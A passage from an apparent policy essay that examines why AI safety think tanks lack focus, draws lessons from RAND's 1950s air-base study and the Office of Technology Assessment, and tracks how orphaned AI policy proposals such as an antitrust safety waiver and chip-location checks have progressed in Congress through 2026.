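Donors are more likely to cause a lack of focus when they don't dictate what grantees study. A donor whose goal is as broad as "reduce catastrophic risk from AI" gives grantees little help in choosing between subjects. A think tank with five donors who have different interests may end up with five programmes. Donors could fix this by being more specific, but that would make the accusation that they dictate research more accurate.

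### Fundraising as an end in itself

Stone argues that think tanks also pursue private interests, beginning with their own growth. They need grants to keep programmes running and protect jobs. These needs are immediate, while influence on public debate is far off and hard to see, so winning the next contract can become an end in itself.

A think tank without a clear problem would look for subjects it could raise money for and then find a reason to study them. Its agenda would follow the news and the latest calls for proposals, and it would seldom close a programme, because that would mean dismissing people.

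Stone was writing about think tanks in general, before AI safety think tanks existed. The conditions she describes apply to them too, since a typical Coefficient grant lasts only one or two years. But a broad agenda is weak evidence that an organisation is chasing grants. GovAI's range, for example, widened in 2025, when AI was affecting many more areas of policy. It is more telling if an organisation has turned down money for work outside its priorities, or closed a funded programme because its problem was solved, since either shows that it is not treating fundraising as an end in itself.

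### Careers and fellowships

Stone describes think tanks as places where staff can develop their careers, since people with political ambitions learn about policy there and get to know the people who make it. Henry Kissinger, for example, was once a scholar at the Council on Foreign Relations.

Careers can even be a reason for founding an organisation. In 2001 Ken Baer, who had written speeches for Al Gore, warned that Democrats had nowhere to put the policy experts leaving the Clinton administration, himself included. Troy counts such worries among the reasons the Center for American Progress opened in 2003. He sees this as part of a pattern in which a party that loses an election gains a think tank.

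Researchers who hope to enter government may prefer to write about many subjects and avoid offending anyone, and they may leave before any of the problems is solved. But ambition can also narrow a researcher's work, because the easiest way to get hired as the expert on a subject such as DNA synthesis screening is to write almost entirely about it.

A three-month fellowship is long enough to write a paper but too short to get to know a congressional committee, so fellows who have to show something at the end will usually write a paper. If a programme takes a new group every few months, each with its own interests, its papers will cover scattered subjects even if nobody in charge wants that.

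This may not matter much if the paper is mainly a training exercise. Training people is one of GovAI's two theories of change, and by that standard a paper that no official reads has still served its purpose if the fellow who wrote it is running a government AI office five years later. Judging such a programme would require knowing where its fellows went and what they did there. The programme should also label training papers clearly so that nobody mistakes them for its research agenda.

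### Novelty and prestige

Advocates complain that research earns more respect than persuasion, and that funders treat repetition as waste. Stone gives some reasons this would happen. Think tanks need to look scholarly to be believed, so their directors stress rigorous methods, peer review and academic-style publications. Many academics also look down on turning existing research into something a busy official can read. But Stone thinks an idea needs repetition to get noticed.

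Open Philanthropy's letter to Green-Lowe partly supports the complaint. Open Philanthropy judged his group by its "counterfactual impact", meaning what would not have happened without it, and counted the presence of other good advocacy groups against it. A senator may start to take a danger seriously only after a fifth organisation has briefed them about it, yet by this standard the fifth briefing adds very little.

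Muehlhauser fits the complaint less well. Under the username lukeprog, he wrote that people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone should make their case "loudly and repeatedly", and that a lack of political will was the greatest barrier to reducing the risk.

If Green-Lowe is right that funders still pay for overlapping papers, they don't consistently treat repetition as waste. This is probably because a researcher can make a familiar argument look new by adding a framework or a case study, while an advocate who delivers the same message to a new committee is visibly repeating it. Funders could correct for this by asking what a paper would let someone do that they can't do now.

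### Why nobody can tell what worked

A charity that gives out mosquito nets can check whether malaria has fallen. Green-Lowe argues that AI safety funders have no equivalent test, since a catastrophe either happens or doesn't, and by the time anyone knows, it will be too late to change the grants. Without results to learn from, funders rely instead on citations, reputation and the opinions of people they trust.

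Some funders admit that it is hard to estimate how much a project reduces risk. A grant-maker once suggested to Green-Lowe that funders should count "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million cut in the chance of catastrophe. A project that reduced the risk by 0.01% would count as 100 micro-dooms. The same person later told him that funders mostly rely on qualitative best guesses because correct estimates are so hard to make. The Long-Term Future Fund scores applications from −5 to +5 and funds those whose average is high enough, but it has no shared criteria for what the score measures.

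Green-Lowe used to help run funding competitions for homelessness services, and would like AI safety funders to adopt the written scoring those competitions used. A rehousing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised and up to three for getting clients health insurance. When a grant-maker objected that advocates would hold pointless meetings to raise their scores, he replied that funders could score the quality of meetings too. He also noted that restaurant inspectors use checklists, and that nobody accuses restaurants of gaming them by keeping their floors clean.

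The comparison is weaker than he suggests. Inspectors know that clean kitchens prevent food poisoning, but nobody knows how much a good meeting with a senator reduces the risk from AI, so a detailed score could give false confidence. Applicants could still learn from published criteria what the funder wants, which the Center for AI Policy says it never found out.

Shared credit makes impact even harder to measure. lukeprog attributes most concrete progress, such as export controls on chips and the EU's draft code of practice, to dozens of people who worked for years behind the scenes. Each of their organisations can truthfully claim to have contributed, and an outsider can't tell which of them mattered. Stone observes that think tanks rarely try to show that their research has enlightened public debate, and instead assume that it trickles down.

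People in the field also lack an agreed plan against which to measure progress. In late 2022 the research group Rethink Priorities surveyed 229 people who knew about AI governance, because it thought the field lacked strategic clarity. The 107 who answered described their overall plan for avoiding disaster and rated 53 "intermediate goals" (steps that might help along the way). The length of that list suggests that priorities were still unsettled when Rethink Priorities published the results in 2023. But respondents rated the goals separately, so a high score didn't mean that someone would fund that goal over the others.

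The disagreement has continued since. Muehlhauser, Green-Lowe and the head of CeSIA could look at the same new law and reach different conclusions about whom to fund.

However, some of the weak feedback is avoidable. A think tank can measure progress on a narrow problem such as DNA synthesis screening, even though nobody can observe how much it has reduced the chance of extinction. An organisation working on a vague problem gets little feedback, and so has little reason to define the problem more precisely.

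### Which causes have the best evidence

Of the proposed causes, weak feedback has the strongest support. Grant-makers and an applicant they rejected both say that feedback is weak, and the grant-makers' account is more credible because they gain nothing by admitting that they rely on guesses. Weak feedback also directly explains broad agendas, because an organisation that never learns which subjects were worth studying has no grounds for dropping any.

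Donors' restrictions on what they fund are the second factor. Muehlhauser confirmed one restriction while defending his employer, and Open Philanthropy's letter shows another, a higher bar for lobbying groups. These restrictions help explain why the field has so many researchers more than why some of their research lacks a clear problem.

The backgrounds of grant-makers and the prestige of novelty are plausible explanations for what AI safety think tanks study, but the evidence for them is largely one rejected applicant's count and correspondence. Fundraising for its own sake and career-building are weaker explanations, because the direct evidence for them comes from other kinds of think tank.

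The claim that donors dictate research questions has the weakest support. The financial ties are well documented and growing, but neither the press reports nor the attacks of September 2026 included an example of a donor rewriting an AI safety think tank's question or conclusions. A draft showing a donor's edits would be stronger evidence than more diagrams of who funds whom.

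## Research that starts from a client's question: RAND and the Office of Technology Assessment

If think tanks drift because nobody is waiting for their answers, one remedy is to take questions from someone who has a decision to make. Such a client meets the second part of the test for problem focus, someone able to act, before the research starts. Two American organisations worked this way for long enough to judge the results. RAND has done research for the US Air Force since the 1940s, and the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) advised Congress from the 1970s until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. RAND's most celebrated early study is an awkward example of the remedy, because its leader decided that the Air Force had asked the wrong question.

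### The cheapest way to build an air base

For the 1952 fiscal year, Congress authorised about $3.5 billion for building air bases, roughly half of it overseas. The Air Force asked RAND how to acquire, build and maintain bases in foreign countries at the lowest cost. *Systems Analysis and Policy Planning*, a 1968 textbook edited by RAND's E. S. Quade and W. I. Boucher, reports that the analyst, Albert Wohlstetter, took the job reluctantly because he thought it was mostly about logistics, and that he spent several months thinking about it before he put a team together.

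By then he had decided that the cost of the bases was the wrong thing to minimise, because the choice of bases would affect the cost and striking power of the whole bomber force. Two bases might cost the same to build, but if one was within easy reach of Soviet airfields, the Air Force could lose every bomber parked there on the first day of a war. He therefore proposed to study the broader question of where the Air Force should base its bombers and how it should operate them from there, and the Air Force let him.

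### Four distances

*Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, the full report by Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954), deals with the bombers that the United States expected to have between 1956 and 1961. The main one was the B-47, which could hit a target 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bomber force, was to have about 1,600 of them, counting reconnaissance versions. In peacetime most would sit on 30 bases in the United States, at least 3,300 nautical miles from the Soviet industrial heartland. When war began, nearly all would move to about 70 bases overseas.

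The team compared bases by four distances: to the targets, to good places to enter Soviet airspace, to supplies in the United States, and to the airfields from which Soviet bombers could attack. A base that did well on one distance could do badly on another. For example, a base close to the targets saves fuel, but the enemy can reach it just as easily.

Refuelling bombers in the air was expensive, and the cost rose faster than the range because each additional tanker added less range than the one before. A B-47 that used tankers to reach 3,600 nautical miles cost three times as much as one flying its normal 1,750, and one that reached 5,200 cost ten times as much. Refuelling on the ground was much cheaper, since a refuelling base added only about 15% to the three-year cost of a wing of B-47s.

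Wohlstetter and colleagues would have recommended bases as close to the Soviet Union as possible if they had considered only flying distance, but they also considered the fourth distance and reached a different answer.

### Bombers on the ground

A single mass attack on SAC in the United States with 120 atomic bombs could destroy 75% to 85% of the medium bombers. With adequate warning, crews could fly most of them away, and losses would fall below 20%. Crews overseas would seldom get that warning, because five-sixths of the planned bases were within 100 miles of the sea, where radar coverage was poor. One medium-sized bomb would typically destroy or badly damage at least 80% of the aircraft parked in the open on a base.

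The team also calculated the cost of defending the overseas bases. A package of more fighters, better radar, dispersed parking and blast protection raised the cost of each bomber bought by 30%, but lowered the cost of each bomber that survived an attack by 35%. These figures imply that the package doubled the share of bombers that survived. A study of how to build bases cheaply would have shown only the extra 30%.

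Even these defences worked only if the Soviet Union had few bombs to spare, because it could use more bombs against extra bases and bigger bombs against stronger shelters. Wohlstetter and colleagues therefore preferred to keep the bombers away from overseas bases that might be attacked. They would station the aircraft in the United States and stop overseas only to refuel, for two or three hours if the base was near enemy territory. The Air Force would have many more refuelling bases than it needed, use them at irregular times, and leave dummy B-47s on some of them.

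The team compared four systems:

| System | Finding |
|---|---|
| Bombers operate from overseas bases near the targets | Reasonable value against a small Soviet attack, very expensive against a large one |
| Bombers operate from overseas bases further back | The worst system, because flights are long and the bases are still vulnerable |
| Bombers operate from the United States and refuel in the air | Less vulnerable, but tankers use up much of the budget |
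| Bombers operate from the United States and refuel on the ground overseas | Cheapest for the damage it could do, and the least affected by the size of the attack |

In one comparison, destroying 80% of a set of Soviet industrial targets cost 3.2 times as much with air refuelling as with ground refuelling.

Nobody knew how many bombs the Soviet Union would have by 1956, so the team tried different numbers. In the smaller case, the Soviet Union committed 30 bombs and 200 aircraft to attacking SAC, and in the larger case 120 bombs and 400 aircraft. The larger attack made the forward bases as expensive as air refuelling but hardly affected the preferred system. Because the Air Force could accept the recommendation without first agreeing on how much the Soviet Union could produce, it was more useful than a precise forecast.

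The study does well on the first three parts of the test. The harm was the loss of bombers on the ground, the Air Force could prevent it, and the number of surviving bombers measured progress. The fourth part, knowing when the work was done, was harder. In the same year, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) warned in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that the defences recommended for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against a ballistic missile that arrived with almost no warning.

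### A 32-page summary before a 430-page report

The team briefed the Air Force on its findings without waiting for the full report. According to RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), the team began work in the summer of 1951, and the following year General Vandenberg, the Air Force's chief of staff, asked for the work to go faster. The team finished in 1953 and gave briefings throughout the headquarters staff and at several commands.

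It also wrote a 32-page Top Secret summary. The full version, about 430 pages, came out in 1954, after an Air Force committee had reported on the findings. The long report was useful for checking the calculations, but most of the persuading happened in person. Green-Lowe's suggestion that researchers spend 5% of the time a paper takes on getting it to somebody with authority looks modest by comparison.

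### What the Air Force did with it

*Systems Analysis and Policy Planning* describes the study as a success. It contributed to a decision to keep SAC's bombers in the United States and use overseas bases only for refuelling and restaging. An Air Force committee later estimated that the recommendations had saved over $1 billion in construction alone.

A later history by RAND researchers, *Winning the Battle of the Airfields* (Vick and Ashby, 2021), complicates this. It reports that the Air Force chose air refuelling, which Wohlstetter's team had rejected as too expensive. Air Force leaders correctly expected the government to pay. The Soviet hydrogen bomb had also made refuelling bases near the Soviet Union more dangerous, and General Curtis LeMay, who led SAC, wanted more of the larger B-52 bombers and did not want to depend on foreign bases. Vick and Ashby cite Fred Kaplan's 1983 history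 of the nuclear strategists for part of this account.

In both accounts, the bombers returned to bases in the United States. The accounts differ on how the bombers would then reach their targets, which the team's cost comparison was mainly meant to decide. The $1 billion figure is also incomplete, because it includes the cost of the bases the Air Force didn't build but not the cost of the tankers it bought instead.

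It is also unclear how much RAND contributed to the move home. Wohlstetter and colleagues wrote in 1954 that the Air Force's plans were already moving towards the system they preferred, and that its heavy bombers used something similar. The 1953 briefings may have prompted some of that movement. But Wohlstetter and his colleagues also attributed changes in the plans to the growing Soviet stockpile, which would have worried generals even without RAND's work.

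Vick and Ashby still think the study was enormously valuable, because it convinced Air Force leaders that their bombers were in danger and that they had to act quickly. This version of its influence, in which the Air Force accepted the warning but chose its own response, is the most believable, though both accounts come from RAND, which has an interest in the story.

The treatment was also incomplete. In its 1956 follow-up, RAND found that a well-planned surprise attack could still prevent a large retaliation. It recommended about fifty measures, costing around 5% of planned spending on SAC and its defence, and complained that the Air Force had plans for most kinds of improvement "but not enough in any of them". An organisation that moved to a new subject after each report would not have found these gaps.

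### Quade's lesson

Quade (1964) gave the story a whole chapter as a case history in *Analysis for Military Decisions*, a collection of RAND lectures for people who commission research. Four years later, *Systems Analysis and Policy Planning* used it to warn against analysts' common habit of accepting the client's first description of the problem and starting to build a model. If the objective is wrong, they are solving the wrong problem, which is worse than choosing the wrong option and giving the client something less than the best system.

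An analyst who rejects the client's question needs some reason to think the replacement is better. The textbook's advice is to try to solve the problem straight away, using the available facts and guessing the rest. Even a rough attempt shows which facts would change the answer and whether the client could use it. With air bases, such an attempt would soon have raised the question of how many bombers would survive an attack.

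This advice means starting with a possible solution in mind, which resembles what critics of AI safety think tanks complain about. In the textbook, however, an early idea about the solution is a mistake only if researchers refuse to give it up as the evidence against it grows. By that standard, a think tank can reasonably begin with a licensing scheme for AI models, provided that it would drop the scheme if its research showed that licences wouldn't reduce the harm.

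Wohlstetter also set a limit on how far an analyst could go. In *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design* (1958), he called framing questions harder than building models, but he thought a good analysis should start and end with the Air Force's objectives, even if it refined them on the way. Under that rule, he could not have advised the Air Force that the United States should give up nuclear weapons. His own new question was much broader than the old one, but it still served the Air Force's aim of having a bomber force that could strike.

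Making a question broader doesn't always improve it. A ministry might ask a think tank how many staff it needs to test AI models, and get back a paper on how society should govern AI. The paper's question is broader and possibly more important, but the ministry can't act on the answer. Wohlstetter's question was better than the original because the Air Force could still act on the answer, and the answer affected far more of what it cared about.

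Some contract researchers would not have been free to spend months deciding what to study. RAND's founders wanted access to the Air Force at every level and "maximum freedom" to set research goals, according to the organisation's fiftieth-anniversary booklet (RAND, 1996). Some of that freedom survives. Part of RAND's Air Force contract pays for research that RAND staff propose, and Vick and Ashby wrote their history under it. This arrangement resembles core funding, which an organisation may spend as it chooses.

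### A client with 535 members

OTA had a more complicated client. Congress created it in 1972 to study the consequences of new technologies, so that members would not have to depend on the executive branch for such information. The House and Senate have 535 voting members between them, who disagree about most things and regularly lose their seats. OTA dealt with this through a fixed procedure:

1. The chair of a congressional committee asked for a study. The chair could act alone, for the committee's senior member from the minority party, or for a majority of its members. OTA's board and director could also propose studies.
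2. OTA's staff turned the request into a plan, and the board decided whether to go ahead. The board had six senators and six representatives, split equally between Democrats and Republicans, plus the director, who had no vote.
3. The staff recruited an advisory panel for the study, usually a dozen or more people from universities, companies and groups with a stake in the subject. The panel criticised the plan and the drafts. It did not write the report or have to agree with it.
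4. Outside experts reviewed the draft, and the board authorised its release.

An advisory panel was useful partly because its members disagreed. If a study concerned pesticides, for example, a manufacturer and an environmental group could both point out errors while there was still time to fix them, and neither could easily claim afterwards that OTA had refused to listen.

OTA's reports usually set out options for Congress, along with the likely consequences of each, and left the choice to members. Recommending an option would have meant taking sides in arguments between the members OTA worked for.

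Bimber (1996), in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, treats this restraint as a way to survive. He argues that experts' behaviour depends on the institution they serve, contrary to the usual view that they become partisan once they get involved in politics. An adviser to a president has one boss and gains by helping that boss win. OTA served committees with members from both parties, and its board was evenly split, so favouring either party would have made enemies who could threaten its survival.

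A drawback of listing options is that somebody else has to argue for one. On Green-Lowe's scale, most OTA reports would be level 3 commentary, two steps below meeting officials, but the scale doesn't account for who requested the work. The first reader of an OTA report was usually the committee that had requested it, and that committee could write a law on the subject.

OTA's work on lie detectors is a strong example of this. In 1983 the Reagan administration wanted to use polygraph tests more widely on government employees, and a House committee asked OTA whether the tests worked. OTA found some evidence that they worked in criminal investigations, but very little that they worked for screening employees. In 1988 Congress banned most private employers from using polygraphs to screen staff. Unions and civil liberties groups had campaigned for the ban, so OTA doesn't deserve all the credit,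 but its findings were directly relevant to Congress's decision.

### Why Congress closed it

In its last years, OTA had about 200 staff, including temporary ones, and a budget of a little over $20 million a year. That is nearly twice what GovAI spent in 2025, without adjusting for inflation. Over its lifetime, OTA produced around 750 reports and papers, on subjects from acid rain to the human genome.

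Members of Congress complained that OTA was slow. A major assessment often took 18 months to two years, and a Congress lasts only two years. By the time a report arrived, the committee might have finished with the bill, or its chair might have left office. OTA could work faster on a narrow question, and the polygraph study took less than a year. But the board's approval, the panels and the outside reviews took time, and without them OTA would have found it harder to keep both parties' trust. A think tank that copied the procedure to get the same trust would have to accept some of the delay.

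Republicans won control of both houses in November 1994 after promising to shrink the government, starting with Congress's own spending. OTA was a small agency whose work overlapped with that of larger ones. Some conservatives had also distrusted it since 1984, when it published a paper concluding that the chance of a near-perfect defence against Soviet missiles, a personal cause of President Reagan's, was too remote to guide policy. Amo Houghton, a Republican on OTA's board, tried to save the agency, but Congress cut off its money, which saved about 1% of what Congress spent on itself. OTA closed in September 1995. The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress* says the agency was "abruptly dismantled".

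OTA's neutrality may have contributed to its end. It had avoided making enemies, but because both parties could use its reports, neither had much reason to defend it. Bimber compares OTA with three congressional agencies that survived: the Congressional Budget Office, the Congressional Research Service, and the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office. The Budget Office estimates what bills will cost, and the Research Service answers members' questions, often within days. Members would have noticed the loss of either within a week, but many would not have missed OTA until they next needed a two-year study.

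### Freedom to rewrite, or protection from politics

Wohlstetter had one client and could rewrite its question because senior officers were willing to listen. OTA's staff had less freedom to do this. They could refine a request with the committee that made it, but a committee would ask about matters within its own jurisdiction, and a politically divided board had to approve the plan. If the committee that oversaw military construction had asked OTA how to build bases cheaply, OTA would have struggled to respond with a study of nuclear strategy.

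In return, OTA gained protection from partisanship. No single committee chair could order a report that supported a party's position, and anyone could read the result and look for bias. RAND's air-base study was secret, so outsiders couldn't check its assumptions before the Air Force acted on it. The people best placed to criticise it also had an interest in the result, since some of them ran the bases.

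An AI safety think tank working for a single ministry would be closer to RAND, while one advising a parliament would be closer to OTA. RAND's arrangement is better when the client has probably misunderstood the problem, and OTA's is better when both parties will have to accept the answer. AI policy often involves both difficulties, which may be a reason to have more than one kind of organisation.

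### What clients are bad at asking

Clients mostly ask about their current worries. The Air Force asked about construction costs because Congress had just authorised billions of dollars of construction. It is hard to imagine a ministry commissioning research on how to govern highly capable AI systems in 2016, when GovAI began. A field that studied only what clients requested would have had little ready when officials became interested.

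Clients may also want support for a decision they have already made. The Air Force had been planning overseas bases for years when it consulted RAND, and a more obliging analyst could have recommended a cheaper type of runway without questioning the plan. Researchers can guard against this by agreeing at the start to publish the question, the date the client asked it, and the answer, whatever it is. Secret work needs another safeguard, such as review by an office that doesn't gain from the plan.

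A client can also end the contract, which gives researchers a reason to soften an unwelcome finding, even if nobody asks them to. Good work does not guarantee continued funding, since OTA lost its funding after an election and not because a study had gone badly wrong. An organisation with several clients, or with enough money of its own to survive losing one, can speak more freely.

Some problems have no client. If two countries could both lose control of AI systems that neither fully understands, no ministry in either country is responsible for the whole problem. Philanthropy can pay for research on such problems. RAND's extinction paper began without a client's question, and it predictably lacks a named actor, the weakness Green-Lowe complained about. One paper doesn't establish a rule, but researchers who choose their own question should take extra care to identify who could use the answer.

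### AI bodies that have a client today

Government AI institutes have the most obvious clients. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department. Both test AI models and advise officials. Being inside government gives them access that independent think tanks rarely get, but it also exposes them to changes in political priorities. In February 2025 the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute's name also dropped "Safety" a few months later. Ministers can redirect independent national institutes too, but an institute inside a department has even less protection.

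Part of the European AI Office's job is to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, so many of its questions come from the law. The Act also provides for a panel of independent scientists who can formally alert the office to a risk, even if no one there has asked about it. This helps correct the habit of asking only about present concerns, if the office takes the alerts seriously.

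Congress still has no direct replacement for OTA. *Bring in the Nerds* (2018), from the free-market think tank R Street, weighed the arguments for and against reviving it. Revival would mainly require money, because Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the office. In 2019, the Government Accountability Office created a team that assesses new technologies, including AI. The team works for Congress as a whole, but it has no bipartisan board of members of Congress to choose its studies.

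RAND, which is outside government, still does much of its work for public clients. GovAI has advised AI companies on their safety frameworks, which makes them clients of a sort, though they have more to lose from an unwelcome answer than a parliamentary committee does. Most other AI safety think tanks have funders but no client. A funder may want a good report, but it usually doesn't need the result to make a decision.

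An official choosing between these bodies could ask each for an example of a client's question it had changed, and what the client did next. A body that has never changed one may be too timid, or its clients may have asked good questions from the start. A government that wanted some of RAND's freedom and some of OTA's political protection could let its AI institute spend a fifth of its budget on questions its staff choose, and have a cross-party parliamentary committee approve the largest of its other studies.

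## Research that ends in a specific proposal

A think tank without a client can instead require every project to end in something a particular person could adopt, such as a bill, a contract or a letter ready to sign. The researchers then have to decide who should act, which Green-Lowe most often found missing from AI governance papers.

### Eleven ideas in search of a text

In 2025 Green-Lowe listed eleven orphaned policies that had no advocate, and described the work that each one still needed.

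| Policy | What was missing |
|---|---|
| Windfall clause, a promise by AI companies to share out very large profits | Wording for a corporate charter |
| Antitrust waiver for talks about safety | A letter for a Justice Department official to sign |
| Strict liability for harm caused by AI | Draft laws for all 50 states |
| Visas for AI researchers | Who qualifies, and who may grant the visa |
| Compulsory insurance for developers | The minimum cover and the largest permitted deductible |
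| Federal grants for safety research | How much money researchers could use well |
| International crisis hotline | Who answers it, and with what authority |
| Monitoring of large-scale computing | Who inspects, what the penalties are, what the hardware costs |
| Ban or boycott of autonomous weapons | Treaty text and a defensible weight limit |
| Industry standards | Checklists showing which companies comply |
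| Access to models for outside researchers | The minimum access, and the restrictions a company may impose |

Green-Lowe asks researchers to write the missing legislative text, which he thinks is easier than they expect. A useful bill can be three pages long, a textbook on drafting costs about $50, and Congress employs lawyers who tidy up the wording. He advises researchers who prefer to write a white paper to choose one option and give numbers. Writing that the government "could" make owners of advanced chips register them leaves an official with most of the work. In his improved version, the Department of Energy hires three full-time staff to collect and analyse yearly reports on the locations of two named chip models.

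Drafting a proposal can also turn up facts that a literature review would not. When Green-Lowe's group showed its model bill to congressional staff, the staff kept asking which department would run the proposed office. NIST, the federal standards agency, seemed a natural choice, but it doesn't regulate anyone and didn't want to. The group concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new office.

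A specific proposal can still be wrong. One suggestion on the list is to ban autonomous weapons that weigh less than 400 grams, so that nobody can build swarms of small drones to hunt people. But a 450-gram drone might hunt people just as well, and Green-Lowe suspects that the 400-gram limit comes from an 1868 declaration about exploding bullets.

### The antitrust waiver becomes a bill

Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. If two AI companies agreed to hold back a dangerous model for three months, a court might find the agreement illegal. The Institute for Law & AI proposed in 2021 that the government promise not to prosecute companies for discussing minimum safety standards. Four years later, Green-Lowe complained that nobody had drafted a waiver letter, let alone sent one to the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division.

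A letter from federal agencies promising not to prosecute would have been the wrong document, because it gives companies no protection against customers who sue. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) points out that a statement by federal agencies doesn't bind private plaintiffs or protect companies from claims under state law. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports a new suit over an alleged slowdown in AI development, which could have harmed paying subscribers. Cybersecurity companies had the same difficulty. In April 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies announced that the law was no obstacle to legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats, but enough doubt remained that Congress wrote the protection into a statute in December 2015.

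The essay's authors work with the Law Reform Institute, which drafted a legislative proposal in 2025 and then advised the offices of four members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican from each chamber. Those members introduced a bill in July 2026. The nine-page text, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), settles most of what the original idea left open:

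- It covers six kinds of risk, among them help with biological weapons, theft of models by China or Russia, and AI that its operators can no longer oversee or switch off.
- Companies may exchange information and assistance about these risks. They may also agree to delay training or releasing a model, provided that they first send the Justice Department a written notice of the risk and the planned restriction.
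- A company that relies on the exemption must prove that it acted in good faith and almost entirely for a safety purpose.
- Price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts stay illegal under the information-sharing exemption.
- The Attorney General can still ask a court to stop a delay that would probably increase the risks overall, perhaps because it lets a less careful competitor take the lead.

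The weakest part of the text is that it keeps the companies' notices secret. Nobody outside the government could count how often companies coordinate, or check whether their delays match the dangers they cite. The Justice Department could publish a yearly count without revealing anything sensitive.

The sponsors also argue for the bill differently from its drafters. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from the Republican sponsor's office, presents it as a defence against Chinese espionage. The Just Security essay makes that case too, but adds that it is getting harder to keep control of capable models.

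People disagree about whether antitrust law keeps AI companies from cooperating. Green-Lowe thinks companies aren't very afraid of it, and that executives use it as an excuse to stop engineers from pursuing safety agreements. Just Security calls it a central factor, and quotes the director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members would benefit from an exemption. He testified that the members had not even discussed how to counter "distillation" (copying a model by training another on its answers).

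Opponents suspect those companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration sees it as an attempt to keep competitors out. That report concerns a broad exemption, while the bill puts the burden of proof on the companies. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. In November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether existing law was enough.

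### Everyone pushing their own idea

Some readers of Green-Lowe's list doubted that the field needed more drafting. A commenter from CeSIA called the AI safety movement "highly uncoordinated", with everybody pushing their own idea, and thought this might do harm by default. The commenter argued that more people agree about the risks than about the solutions, so explaining the risks might be more urgent than pressing for any one policy. If eleven organisations each finished a bill, they would also compete for the little time a staffer has to consider them.

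Green-Lowe replied that he had tried to get American groups to coordinate, with limited success. The groups have different funders, principles and interests, and won't settle on one task just because they know what the others are doing.

Another commenter thought there should be far more ideas than drafts, because a few policies probably do most of the good and some that look promising turn out to be harmful. In a quick sorting, the commenter rated only three of the eleven as robustly good and important: the antitrust waiver, the hotline and compute monitoring. Green-Lowe accepted that the field might propose five to ten times as many ideas as it drafts, but he objected that it spends five to ten times as many hours on proposing as on drafting, when an idea should take less time than a draft. Neither knew of an organisation that specialises in turning other people's general proposals into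 legislation.

Groups can coordinate when their demands are less detailed. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other organisations, including the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the Senate asking, at a minimum, for binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The letter doesn't specify which agency should set the standards or what an audit must include. Some organisations probably wouldn't have signed if it had.

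### What has moved since 2025

Apart from the antitrust waiver, compute monitoring has made the most progress. The bill that contains it, the Chip Security Act, would require exported AI chips to have some way of showing that they have not been smuggled to a forbidden country. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) lists several acceptable methods, including inspections, company certifications and "pings".

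A ping is a signal sent from a trusted server at a known location to the chip and back. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. The chip industry's trade association called such requirements "potentially infeasible". However, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays a congressman's account that Nvidia representatives had told him they could do it.

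The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to none, according to Legis1, but extended the Commerce Department's deadline for imposing the first requirement from 180 days to a year. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the bill should require surprise inspections instead of "periodic" ones, because smugglers who know the date can move the chips. Rehman has no legal training, but nuclear inspectors also learned that inspections should be a surprise.

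The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that by 9 December 2026 the House had put the Chip Security Act into its final defence bill and Congress was on track to pass it. Lawmakers were persuaded by a hearing the week before, at which senators asked Nvidia's chief executive whether he had knowingly helped chips reach China. A year earlier, Nvidia had led a lobbying effort to strip a similar measure from that year's defence bill. Even if the act passes, it will cover only part of what Green-Lowe wanted, because a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it or what they are training.

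Three other policies on the list have close relatives in Congress:

- *Liability.* In September, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described talks about a "duty of care", under which the government could ask developers to show that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm. Strict liability goes further, because a developer pays for the harm even after taking every reasonable step.
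- *Standards.* A Senate bill described in Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) would set up a framework for testing models before deployment.
- *Outside access.* A bipartisan House bill, reported in the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, would make large developers undergo independent audits, though it is auditors who would get access and not researchers in general.

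The remaining six proposals have had less visible effect. The government went against the one on visas in September 2025, when it put a $100,000 fee on many new applications for skilled workers. As of August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one enacted law, which concerns intimate images published without consent. The law firm's list is selective and leaves out company actions, state laws and treaties, which some of the six would require.

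So two of the commenter's three favourites are the two that advanced furthest, but little of that progress can be credited to Green-Lowe's list, because Senator Tom Cotton had already introduced the Chip Security Act when the list came out.

### Paying for a vaccine before it exists

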